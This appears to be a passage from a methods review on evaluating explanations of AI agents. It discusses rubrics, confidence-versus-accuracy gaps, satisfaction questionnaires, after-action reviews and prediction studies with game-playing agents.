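All these tests limit people to the questions researchers thought of. Asking people to write an account of how the agent works can reveal beliefs that nobody anticipated. Researchers score the accounts with a rubric. For the soldier, they might give one point for saying that it puts farmers before hunting and another for saying how close a skeleton has to be before the soldier reacts, but nothing for "it tries to win". At least two people should score the accounts without knowing who saw explanations.

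A rubric should also distinguish false beliefs from ignorance. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), participants described how a nuclear power plant works before an experiment with a simulated one. Two students sorted the answers into no knowledge, some and a lot, and put both incorrect and blank answers in the lowest category. That was adequate for checking that the groups started out similar, but it would be risky for judging what people believe about an agent, because a farmer who wrongly expects the soldier to come to the rescue is in more danger than one who doesn't know what the soldier will do.

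Written accounts favour people who write well, and participants can pass by repeating phrases from the explanations. They may also be unable to apply what they wrote. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025), 69 people each used one of two versions of an AI prototype. Those who used the improved version had significantly better mental models of the AI's reasoning, but they were not significantly better at predicting its next move. They may have understood the AI in general but not well enough to work out particular moves, or the prediction test may have missed a real difference. With only one of these measures, the researchers would have reached a simpler and less reliable conclusion.

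### What people can do once the agent has gone

An agent can make people perform well without teaching them anything, so some studies remove it before the test. Matarese and colleagues gave 55 people half an hour to learn to run the simulated power plant, without telling them the goal or the rules. A talking computer agent helped 22 of them, a humanoid robot helped another 22, and the other 11 had no help. Those with help could ask what their agent would do and why. It answered using a decision tree it had learned through reinforcement learning. For example, it might say that it would add water because the level in the steam generator was low.

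Everyone then ran the plant alone for ten minutes and took a test on its goals and rules, including how to apply them to new scenarios. The people who had taught themselves did significantly better on the test than three of the four assisted groups (the paper is inconsistent about which group was the exception), although the researchers had expected the assisted groups to do better. The self-taught people did not run the plant any better when alone.

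During training, the self-taught group had taken more actions and damaged the plant more often. Matarese and colleagues think this exploration taught them how the plant worked, while the assisted groups relied too much on advice. Those groups also lost time waiting for spoken answers. The experiment can't show that explanations themselves did harm, because no group received the agent's advice without the option to ask why. With about 11 people in each group, the result also needs repeating.

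The test covered the plant rather than the agent, so people who had never encountered the agent could do well on it. This is the right test for a tutor, which is meant to teach people to manage without it. To find out whether people understand the soldier, researchers would have to keep it but remove its messages, then have people predict its moves or plan around them.

The study also shows why changed behaviour is weak evidence of understanding. Some of the assisted participants received contrastive explanations, which gave a reason why the agent chose its action rather than the one they had intended. While working with the computer, they made decisions faster than participants who received ordinary explanations, but they didn't do significantly better on the test.

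### Time and teamwork

Response time is easy to record, and slow answers may be a sign that an explanation is hard to understand. But the measurements are noisy, and participants who give up and guess will answer quickly. Gyevnar and Towers suggest recording time alongside accuracy so that researchers can check, for instance, whether correct answers took longer.

A team's goal may be speed. Paleja and colleagues timed how long the player and robot took to finish the house. Gyevnar and Towers similarly propose counting what a team achieves, such as the size of the harvest. These measures are the closest to what users want, but a good player can do well while ignoring the agent. Paleja and colleagues had each participant build the house alone first, and found that this time was strongly related to how well the participant later did with the robot. Without the solo build, they could easily have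 mistaken skill at Minecraft for good teamwork.

Gyevnar and Towers also propose counting conflicts, such as when teammates block each other's way, attempt the same job or miscommunicate. These can reveal a coordination problem that doesn't show in the final score. But conflicts are hard to measure, because researchers have to decide what counts as one, and a team can avoid them by achieving very little. In Gyevnar and Towers's example, a farmer and a soldier who can't coordinate may stay side by side, which keeps the farmer safe and both out of each other's way, but hardly any farming gets done.

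### Comparing people with an ideal user

If explanations raise the harvest by 6%, that could be nearly all the improvement that was possible or only a small part of it. To distinguish these cases, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation's value by the improvement in decisions it makes possible and comparing that improvement with what an ideal user could achieve with the same information.

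Researchers first specify a decision: the available actions, the unknown fact that determines which is best, how likely each possibility is, and a score for each outcome. Suppose the farmer must decide whether to cross the bridge, and gets one point for crossing when the soldier will follow or for staying when it won't. The soldier follows 60% of the time. The ideal user knows how often it has followed in each kind of situation and always makes the choice with the highest expected score.

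| Who decides | Points per decision (invented) |
|---|---|
| Ideal user who can't see the map | 0.60 |
| Players without explanations | 0.70 |
| Players with explanations | 0.76 |
| Ideal user who can see the map | 0.90 |

Guo and colleagues define three values, which in this example are:

- theoretic value = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, the most that anyone could gain from using the map
- potential complementary value = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, the part of this gain that the players' own decisions don't already capture
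- behavioural value = 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06, the improvement that the explanations actually cause.

The explanations gave these players 30% of the improvement still available to them. The ideal user without the map always crosses, just as the guesser in the prediction test always answers "north". If players without explanations score below 0.60, the researchers should suspect a problem with the task, because telling those players that the soldier usually follows would raise their scores.

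Guo and colleagues also prove that explanations have no value for an ideal user. The software computes an explanation from the model's inputs and output, so someone who sees all of these and can use them perfectly learns nothing new from it. Explanations help real people because they may overlook some of this information or be unable to work out what it implies. The proof applies to a game only if the player sees everything the soldier sees. If the soldier can see a skeleton beyond the edge of the player's screen, an explanation of the soldier's action could tell even an ideal user something new.

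Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends calculating the theoretic value before recruiting anyone. If it is small, no explanation could help much with that task. Researchers should next have some people make decisions without explanations to see how much room for improvement is left, and only then run the full experiment.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier studies in which an AI helped people classify text. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left room for help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the method still needs a placebo group. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost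 nothing to what people could already tell, and accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this result.

They have not tried the method on an agent whose actions affect what happens next. In the soldier's game, the choice to cross the bridge affects every later decision, so calculating the ideal user's score would mean finding the best way to play the whole game alongside this soldier. That may be feasible on a small grid, but probably not in StarCraft.

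The method also assumes that the score is the right measure. In reply to a reader's comment, Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover explanations that are valuable because the decision problem is badly specified. For example, the soldier's explanations might reveal that it protects the player by abandoning the other farmers. A player who then sends the soldier to help those farmers may harvest less and score worse, despite understanding its behaviour.

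## How can feeling that one understands be told apart from understanding?

People tend to overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as bicycles. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Their participants rated how well they understood something, wrote an explanation of how it works, and rated their understanding again. They also answered questions that required this understanding and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell as they tried to explain or apply what they thought they knew.

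*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the later research, which found that the illusion is stronger for causes than for facts, procedures or film plots. People can easily tell whether they know the capital of a country, but less easily whether an explanation is complete. They also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. A player who knows that the soldier reacts to skeletons, farmers and bridges may feel that they understand it without knowing what it does when a skeleton threatens two farmers at once.

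### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion. Participants acted as private lenders on an imaginary website. A model predicted each applicant's risk of failing to repay, and the interface coloured each fact about the applicant according to how much it had raised or lowered the prediction. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. SHAP, a widely used method, produced these feature attributions from a real model, but the model only scored loan requests and was not an agent.

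Each explanation covered one applicant, and participants had to work out how the model behaved in general. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 1 meant they could name the information the model used and 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the values interacted. After exploring the explanations, they described the model in 50 to 100 words, predicted its answers to eight questions, and saw how many they got right. Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher. Another 107 did it alone online, and also rated their understanding at the start, when they had seen only the model's predictions.

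| When people rated their understanding | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its answers | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing a description lowered the supervised group's ratings of their own understanding but made no significant difference online, where people spent much less time on it. Making predictions did not lower the ratings in either group. Most of the online group's loss of confidence came when they saw their results. A researcher who had asked them to rate their understanding after the test, but before showing them their scores, would have concluded that they understood the model fairly well.

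The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have produced 1.86. The explanations therefore closed only about 16% and 13% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, respectively. The online group's answers were further from the right ones on average, but participants in that group were more confident in their answers.

The experiment can't show that the explanations caused the illusion, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The online participants already rated themselves 4.33 after seeing a table of unexplained predictions. The final drop may mean that people who had just got three out of eight questions right were correcting an inflated view of themselves, or it may mean that a hard test had discouraged them. An easier test might have left the ratings unchanged.

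It is also unclear how strong the illusion would be with an agent. Someone who plays beside the soldier constantly finds out whether it does what they expected, whereas the lenders had to wait for their results. But this helps only if the player forms an expectation before the soldier moves. A player who watches it cross the bridge and then thinks "of course" has not tested their understanding. Researchers could easily adapt the procedure to measure the illusion. Players would rate their understanding of the soldier, describe its policy, predict its moves in new situations and then see the answers, rating their understanding again after each step. A second group that never saw the soldier's explanations should do the same.

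### What the questionnaires measure

In most studies that include questions about understanding, participants answer them only once, at the end, usually as part of a longer questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | What people rate | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction scale (Hoffman and colleagues) | Whether the explanation is understandable, detailed enough and useful | Whether they can use it correctly |
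| Trust scale (Hoffman and colleagues) | Whether they have confidence in the system and find it predictable and reliable | Whether the system deserves that confidence |
| Godspeed | How likeable, intelligent and lifelike a robot or agent seems | Whether they know why it acts as it does |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own success | Whether the effort taught them anything |

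A questionnaire can show how people felt about an agent and, if researchers assigned the groups at random, whether explanations changed that feeling. The satisfaction scale comes closest to covering understanding, but Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that it relies on the judgement of experts in explainable AI and was never meant for untrained people.

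In a 30-item survey for ordinary users, based partly on earlier questionnaires, people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, so the total ranges from 30 to 210. The items show how much wording can matter. People can rate "I understood the agent's reasoning" from a general impression, but to rate whether they could have applied the reasoning to new problems without the agent's suggestions, they have to imagine a task they might fail. The second item is probably better, although it still measures only what people believe they could do.

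About a third of the items are negative, such as "I could not follow the agent's decision-making process", and the researchers reverse the scores for these. Someone who agrees with everything then gets a middling total instead of a very high one. But negative wording also causes errors. One item begins "I do not think most people would", so people have to disagree with a negative to give a favourable answer. Tired participants, or those reading in a second language, could easily choose the wrong end of the scale.

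Silva and colleagues found that the survey items fell into three groups, about how transparent, usable and easy to reproduce the agent's reasoning was. Within each group, people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was above 0.8 for all three). That makes the survey more dependable than a single question, but people can still misjudge their own understanding consistently across items.

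People who received no explanations still averaged 158 out of 210 on a survey about explanations, not far below the 164 to 177 of most other groups. They had seen the agent's suggestions and perhaps treated those as explanations. A score that looks high may therefore mean very little without a comparison group, and even the people in that group may not be answering the intended question.

People also use rating scales differently, depending on their temperament, background and experience with technology. To account for this, Silva and colleagues had everyone complete the survey after five practice questions, before anyone saw an explanation, and adjusted the final scores for these initial scores. Random assignment also helps, because each group should get a similar mix of generous and harsh raters.

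Neither precaution makes it safe to compare raw scores between studies. Shymanski and colleagues recruited online workers in the United States for their chess experiment. About 98% were white, and most had degrees. If another team got higher ratings from engineering students in a different country, the difference could be due to the participants rather than the explanations.

### When liking and performance come apart

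Silva and colleagues used their survey in an experiment with 286 people. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them. A virtual agent suggested answers and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation, such as a small decision tree or a list of similar cases, or none. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested styles of explanation rather than software that produces them.

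People who rated the explanations higher also tended to trust the agent more, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between ratings and the number of correct answers was only 0.15. Squaring these correlations shows that ratings shared about 31% of their variation with trust but only 2% with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was statistically significant, but far too weak to estimate a person's score from their rating.

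Even the weak relationship may not mean that clearer explanations helped. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question and completed the survey at the end, so those who did well could have given the explanations some of the credit. The stronger correlation with trust could also have another explanation. Silva and colleagues point out that the two questionnaires share no questions, but someone in a generous mood may still rate both highly.

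Comparing the groups avoids some of these difficulties. People rated percentage scores for each answer as significantly less explainable than every other kind of explanation. They gave significantly higher ratings to explanations of what would have changed the agent's answer than to no explanation. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust or how often they took the agent's advice. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in accuracy, but it gave no evidence that the best-rated explanation improved people's answers.

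#### The chess assistant

Shymanski and colleagues found that satisfaction with the chess assistant did not differ significantly between people who got useful reasons, empty reasons or none (p = 0.851). Average satisfaction was, if anything, highest without explanations. These results do not support their claim that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

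What the ratings missed was a difference in learning. The researchers scored each puzzle with a formula that rewards both accuracy and speed:

score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

| | No explanation | Empty reason | Useful reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the assistant's help | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test, without help | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

During practice, people given empty reasons did best, significantly better than people given none. But in the test they did worst, significantly worse than people who had been given useful reasons. Perhaps the messages encouraged them to follow the assistant without teaching them what to look for. They did not notice that the reasons were empty, since they rated the messages' explanatory power no lower than the other groups did.

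The advantage of useful reasons over no explanation was not significant. The evidence is also weaker than the 208 attempts in the test results suggest, because they came from only 70 people and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The researchers also discarded 163 other attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes.

Shymanski and colleagues predicted that useful and empty reasons would be equally satisfying, and they count the lack of a difference in satisfaction as support. But with 32 and 35 people in those groups, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is safer to conclude that the survey alone would not have distinguished the three versions, whereas the test puzzles did distinguish useful reasons from empty ones.

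#### Language-model explanations of an agent

The search and rescue studies are closer to the soldier's situation, because participants had to make sense of an agent's moves. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of explanations and asked which was more helpful for understanding what the agent had done. Across 1,106 answers, people preferred explanations based on the path through a decision tree to those based on sample records of the agent's behaviour. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones.

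About half of the explanations based on sample records contained a false statement or faulty reasoning. Participants liked these no less than the ones without errors, even though they had seen what the agent did next and so had some chance to check. The study can't show whether the errors damaged their understanding, because participants only said what they preferred, and only the language model had to predict the agent's next action.

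*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the 2025 study, added the missing test. Its participants predicted the agent's next action and, in a separate task, said which of two explanations was more helpful.

| Comparison | Which did people prefer? | Which led to better predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree path or sample records | No significant difference | Tree path |
| Tree path or fixed template | Tree path | Tree path |
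| Tree path or human expert | Human expert | No significant difference |

Preference and prediction agreed in only one of the three comparisons. The comparison with sample records matters most, because someone choosing by preference could easily have picked explanations that were much less useful for prediction. In interviews, some participants said they knew an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. They were judging whether the explanation was reasonable rather than whether it was right about this agent.

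The comparison with the human expert is less certain. The analysis had only 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not, so it could have missed a real difference.

As in 2023, errors had little effect on what people liked. False statements made explanations significantly less popular only in the comparison with the template. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations* concludes that people can't reliably detect such statements, but this goes somewhat beyond its data. The odds that people marked an explanation as false were about 1.6 times as high when it contained an error, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 10. The study was therefore too small to show whether people notice errors.

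#### Approving a faulty specification

People can also be too willing to approve a precise description of what an agent will do. Engineers sometimes state requirements for an agent in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. For the soldier, a requirement might be "always stay out of the river, and reach the farmer within ten steps". Researchers often assume people can read such statements and check whether they are adequate.

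Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether a set of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both affected how well people did.

Participants also leaned towards approval, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. Someone who approves 70% of specifications without being able to tell valid from invalid will be right about 70% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. A test of mostly valid specifications would make this person look competent, so researchers should report the two figures separately. Accuracy on the invalid ones matters more for safety, because approving one could let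 a dangerous agent into use.

This is not quite the same as overconfidence, because a person can approve a specification despite serious doubts or reject one with complete certainty. To find out whether people know when they are likely to be wrong, researchers have to ask them how sure they are.

### Measuring the gap

Satisfaction ratings and test scores are in different units, so researchers can't subtract one from the other. They can avoid this problem by asking, after each test question and before revealing the answer, for the percentage chance that the person's answer is right. If a question has four equally likely options, a pure guess should get a confidence of 25%. Two calculations then describe each person or group:

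gap = mean confidence − percentage of answers correct

sensitivity = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong

A positive gap means overconfidence. The two results can differ, because someone who is overconfident overall may still be less sure of their wrong answers, and so know when to be careful. A third calculation, the correlation across people between mean confidence and score, shows whether more confident people also understand more.

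In an invented example, five players read the soldier's explanations, and each then answers ten questions about what it will do in new situations.

| Player (invented) | Correct | Mean confidence | Gap | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | −5 | 80% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 80% | +10 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 70% | +10 | 80% | 55% |
| D | 50% | 85% | +35 | 85% | 85% |
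| E | 40% | 75% | +35 | 60% | 85% |
| All | 60% | 77% | +17 | 78% | 75% |

The group is overconfident by 17 percentage points, and its confidence is only about 3 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Individual players differ widely. Player A is slightly underconfident and has good reason to hesitate when unsure. Player E is more confident when wrong than when right, which makes E the player most likely to follow the soldier into trouble. Player D is as overconfident as E, but D's confidence is uninformative rather than misleading.

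The correlation between confidence and score is −0.14, so asking these players how sure they are would not identify those who understand the soldier. A real study would need at least dozens of people, because five are far too few to estimate a correlation.

To measure the effect of the explanations, researchers also need a group that doesn't receive them. Suppose that group gets 55% of the answers right with a mean confidence of 60%, a gap of 5 points. The explanations then raised accuracy by 5 points and confidence by 17, which widened the gap by 12. Players who received explanations understood the soldier a little better but overestimated their understanding much more. Researchers who reported only accuracy or only confidence would count this as a success.

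Both groups must answer the same questions, because the gap between confidence and accuracy depends partly on the difficulty of the test. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Researchers can also reward honest estimates, for example by deducting (c − r)² from a bonus, where c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 70% sure loses 0.21 on average by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

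In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) collected this kind of data from 200 people, though for models that predict disease risk rather than for agents. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. The explanation settled one statement but not the other, so the correct answer to the second was that it was impossible to tell. For instance, a chart showed how the prediction changed with a patient's body mass index and blood sugar. Participants had to judge whether these were the two most influential of all seven factors, which the chart did not show.

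When the explanation settled the question, people were right about 64% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of explanation, and their mean confidence was 72 out of 100. When it left the question open, their mean confidence fell only to 67, although they were right no more than 39% of the time with any kind of explanation, a gap of at least 27 points. People rated how confident they were rather than giving a probability, so these gaps are approximate.

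Confidence was a useful guide to understanding only on questions the explanation settled, where people who answered correctly were more confident. On questions it left open, people who wrongly thought the explanation gave them the answer were more confident than those who saw that it didn't, and the difference was significant for two of the four kinds of explanation. People also tended to read too much into the explanations they understood best.

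The same could happen with an agent's explanations. "I am going north because a skeleton is near the farmer" explains one move. It doesn't show whether the soldier would still go north if that meant leaving another farmer, but a player might assume that it wouldn't. A test of how well players understand the soldier should therefore include questions they can't answer from its explanations, with "can't tell" as an option. Otherwise, researchers will find out whether players understood the explanations but not whether they recognise when the explanations don't cover something.

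### What ratings are still good for

Ratings are still useful, because people's own reports are direct evidence of whether they will want to use an agent and how hard they find it to work with. Test scores don't measure either of these. A player who finds the soldier's messages irritating will turn them off, however much they would have helped, and two players can score equally well when one finds the messages effortless to follow and the other finds them exhausting.

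Ratings can still predict behaviour poorly. In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants who trusted the agent more did not take more of its advice. But they worked with it for only about 25 minutes and couldn't switch it off, so the study didn't test whether trust affects long-term use. Researchers who collect ratings because they care about adoption should, where possible, also record whether people keep the explanations on when they have the choice.

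The feeling of understanding also affects whether people ask questions. Zhang and colleagues gave ten people five minutes at a time to question a language model about the search and rescue agent. Many assumed that the agent would rescue people as soon as it could, and they found the conversation helpful only when the agent surprised them by exploring first. Someone who doesn't feel confused has no obvious reason to ask for an explanation, even if their idea of the agent is wrong and just happens to fit what it has done so far.

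A mismatch between ratings and performance is therefore a finding in itself. If people understand the soldier but dislike its messages, the designers may only need to change the wording or timing. But making the messages more pleasant could do harm if people already like them and still can't predict the soldier. Experienced Minecraft players rated an explaining robot more highly but worked more slowly with it, a mismatch that couldn't have been seen from ratings or speed alone.

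Researchers may also be able to reduce the gap. Chromik and colleagues suggest making their sequence of describing, predicting and seeing the answers part of how people first learn to use a system. In their study, 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the online ones agreed that the sequence had helped them judge their own understanding. Because this is also a self-rating, a follow-up would have to test whether people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely on new questions.

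## What happens when people watch, predict or debug an agent?

Chromik and colleagues suggest that new users describe a system, predict what it will do and then see the answers. A team at Oregon State University, one of the developers in the DARPA programme, had already used a similar routine with game-playing agents. The team collected its first results in 2018, and each later study responded to a disappointment in the one before, so the studies are worth reading in order.

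### A tank with four targets

For the first study, in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) built a small game. A learned agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and must attack one object each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends. A large enemy fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage in return, and the tank carries its remaining health into the next map. The researchers avoided the full StarCraft II partly because it has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions, and people engrossed in such a game can miss the decision being studied.

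The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course, and most played strategy games. In a two-hour session, each worked through the same 14 decisions. They clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack, gave a reason, and then saw what the tank did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants saw the explanation for each move only after predicting it, so they couldn't use it to make that prediction.

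At the end, every participant described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions against four principles: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The designers wanted the agent to follow these principles, so the accuracy of the answer key depended partly on how well training had worked.

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = .005). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation, but this is weak evidence against either of them because each group had only about 31 people. The F statistic for the significant comparison implies a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, which is close to the smallest effect that groups of this size can reliably detect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning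 to Mere Mortals*, the conference report of the same experiment, also pooled the groups and found that everyone who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than everyone who hadn't. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086).

People who saw the combination reported a disproportionately high mental workload. This is plausible, because the software calculated 35 saliency maps for each possible target, five for each of the six types of reward and five for the total.

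The prediction results were much less encouraging. Reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but success varied so much between decisions that no group did best throughout. In some situations, people with both explanations predicted worse than everyone else. Dodge and colleagues also found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions, although a run of harder decisions could have hidden some learning.

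Someone who describes the agent well can easily be bad at predicting what it will do. For example, a person who has learned that the tank prefers large, healthy enemies still doesn't know whether it will attack a large, damaged fort or a small, healthy one.

### An agent that looks ahead

The team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent model of the tank because it had none itself. It was model-free, so it estimated future reward but did not predict what would happen next. The team therefore built the StarCraft-based agent, which plans with a look-ahead tree. In its game, Tug-of-War, two computer players buy troops that march down two lanes towards the enemy's bases. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines.

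Twenty-two students who had played strategy games then tried to assess an agent. Eleven saw explanations from the agent's look-ahead tree. The other 11 used the same interface with a model-free agent, so they saw only the options at the current decision. The researchers counted "explanation-informed" statements, which were remarks that drew on the explanation to discuss the AI's reasoning at a decision.

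| Type of statement | Model-free (11 people) | Model-based (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads off what the explanation shows | 7 | 23 |
| Draws an inference from it | 9 | 16 |
| Reports a flaw, or finds the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |
| People who made at least one | 5 | 10 |

Dodge and colleagues call this encouraging, which seems about right. The counts don't show whether the statements were correct, and more than half of the 28 extra statements only described what was on the screen. A tree also gives people more to talk about than a list of current options. The number of people who used the explanations at all is perhaps the fairest comparison, but with groups this small, the difference between five people and ten could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06, Fisher's exact test).

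Dodge, Khanna and colleagues report that participants used the model-based explanations in the tree to falsify the agent's predictions. One participant, for example, saw that only two immortals had appeared and concluded that the agent's prediction of marines was wrong. Reward bars are also predictions, but the next round of play can seldom prove them wrong because each bar adds up all the future reward of one type.

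### A review borrowed from the army

Some participants in the 22-person study used the explanations, while others barely used them. The team concluded that people had to work out how to study the agent while they were studying it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) warn in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that without a set process, people may assess the same agent very differently just because they used different methods.

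The US Army had faced a similar problem with debriefing soldiers, and in the mid-1970s it devised the After-Action Review. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning agents. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. The assessor then repeats a short cycle for each decision or group of decisions:

1. Say what should happen next.
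2. Watch, and say what did happen.
3. Look at the explanation, and say why it happened.
4. Say what they have learned, for example what they would change about the agent's decisions.

After the last cycle, the assessor sums up what they have learned from all of them.

In the earliest trial, eleven people thought aloud and wrote their answers on index cards, and the explanations were pictures drawn in advance. Across the first studies, people reasoned differently depending on the question. When asked what should happen next, they mostly talked about what could happen, and when asked for improvements, they mostly talked about how to bring about a different result. That is unsurprising given how the questions were worded, and these studies had no comparison group that went without the review.

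Khanna and colleagues tested the effect of a review in the bug-finding experiment with 65 people who knew strategy games. All of them had the same replay and the same full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only one group went through the review. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports per person, against 6.3 in the other group (p < .0001), with significantly better recall and precision. It did better on all ten bugs, and its members were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular bug.

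Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from the review. Filing twice as many reports would tend to turn up more bugs, but it wouldn't be expected to make each report more accurate. Even in the better group, a typical person found only two or three of the ten bugs and filed about 11 reports that didn't match any of them.

It's also unclear which part of the review helped. The team thinks predicting first keeps people from passively going along with whatever the agent does, but did not test this step separately. Khanna and colleagues suspect having people label the problems they found also helped, by encouraging them to think about kinds of bug instead of single instances.

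They distinguish a failure, which is a visibly bad decision, from a fault, which is flawed reasoning that may or may not cause a failure. For example, the soldier might guard the right farmer only because it wrongly predicts that a distant skeleton will teleport. A player watching the game would see a good decision, but someone reading the soldier's predictions could see that it was right only by luck.

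### Why the team came to see explanation as teaching

After the bug hunt, Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an explanation is a learning activity. The same explanations had produced quite different results depending on what people did with them, which is hard to account for if a system simply delivers explanations. Margaret Burnett, one of the researchers, likewise said that explainable AI "is not something you produce or consume", according to Oregon State University.

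In teaching, the test depends on the goal. Similarly, Dodge and colleagues argue that if the goal is for people to interpret an agent, scoring their written descriptions may be a better measure than scoring their predictions of its moves. On that view, the tank study's two results need not conflict. But researchers could also use this argument as an excuse, since almost any explanation will look successful if they choose the goal after seeing which test people passed.

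The teaching view also makes a negative result harder to interpret, because an explanation that fails when people glance at it might work with a better exercise. But exercises take time. Khanna and colleagues give the example of a test pilot deciding when a human should override an AI-controlled aircraft, who could reasonably spend hours on a structured review. Someone who must act immediately, such as a farmer when skeletons are crossing the bridge, doesn't have that time.

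### Which steps needed a built agent

Drawings were enough to try out the review questions. The tank study needed a trained agent because the agent's actual choices were the correct answers in the prediction test. Researchers could have drawn both sets of explanations by hand for the 22-person comparison, but then they would have decided how coherent the look-ahead agent's plans appeared, which was part of what they wanted to find out.

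The debugging task depended most on having a fully built agent, because the agent's flaws, such as predicting that a damaged base would regain health, arose during training. Researchers who invented flaws would have chosen ones they could already imagine, and would have had to guess how each would appear in the explanation.

### Predicting a StarCraft player

In a 2020 study, Madumal and colleagues tested whether their causal explanations helped people predict the behaviour of an agent in a simplified StarCraft II. They recruited 120 people in the United States through an online marketplace, put 30 in each of four groups, and showed them clips from a recorded game. After each of five clips, participants could ask why the agent had taken an action or why it hadn't taken another. The software had generated the answers in advance from the fitted causal model, and showed each one beside the relevant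 part of the causal graph.

Participants then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. Four questions relied on a causal chain they had already seen, but with different numbers, and the other four required combining chains. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one, and a wrong answer none.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
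| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Explanations naming a relevant variable | 8.97 |
| No explanations | 8.53 |

Participants made more correct predictions with the simpler causal explanations than with no explanations (p = .006) or with relevant-variable explanations (p = .034), which supported the hypothesis about understanding. The difference was about 1.2 predictions out of eight. The group given the more detailed causal explanations didn't differ significantly from any other group. Participants did slightly worse on questions that required them to combine chains. Those who asked more questions didn't score higher.

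The second hypothesis, that better understanding would increase trust, was not supported. The groups didn't differ significantly in how confident they were in the agent or how predictable, reliable or safe they found it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction to develop trust, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If the agent did play poorly, it was reasonable for participants who understood it better not to trust it more.

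People predicted the agent better with causal explanations than with relevant-variable ones, but didn't report understanding it significantly better. They did rate the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from the same period, shows how much the result depends on the task. Its 90 participants each saw three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation for each. Causal explanations raised correct predictions from 38% to 53% in the combat game, but only from 62% to 71% in a rescue task and from 46% to 50% in a cooperative building task. Neither of the smaller gains was significant. The gain in the combat game was significant when the test treated the 120 predictions in each condition as independent (p = .019), but not quite when it compared people's scores (p = .056). The second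 analysis is safer because each person made four of the predictions, so they may not be independent.

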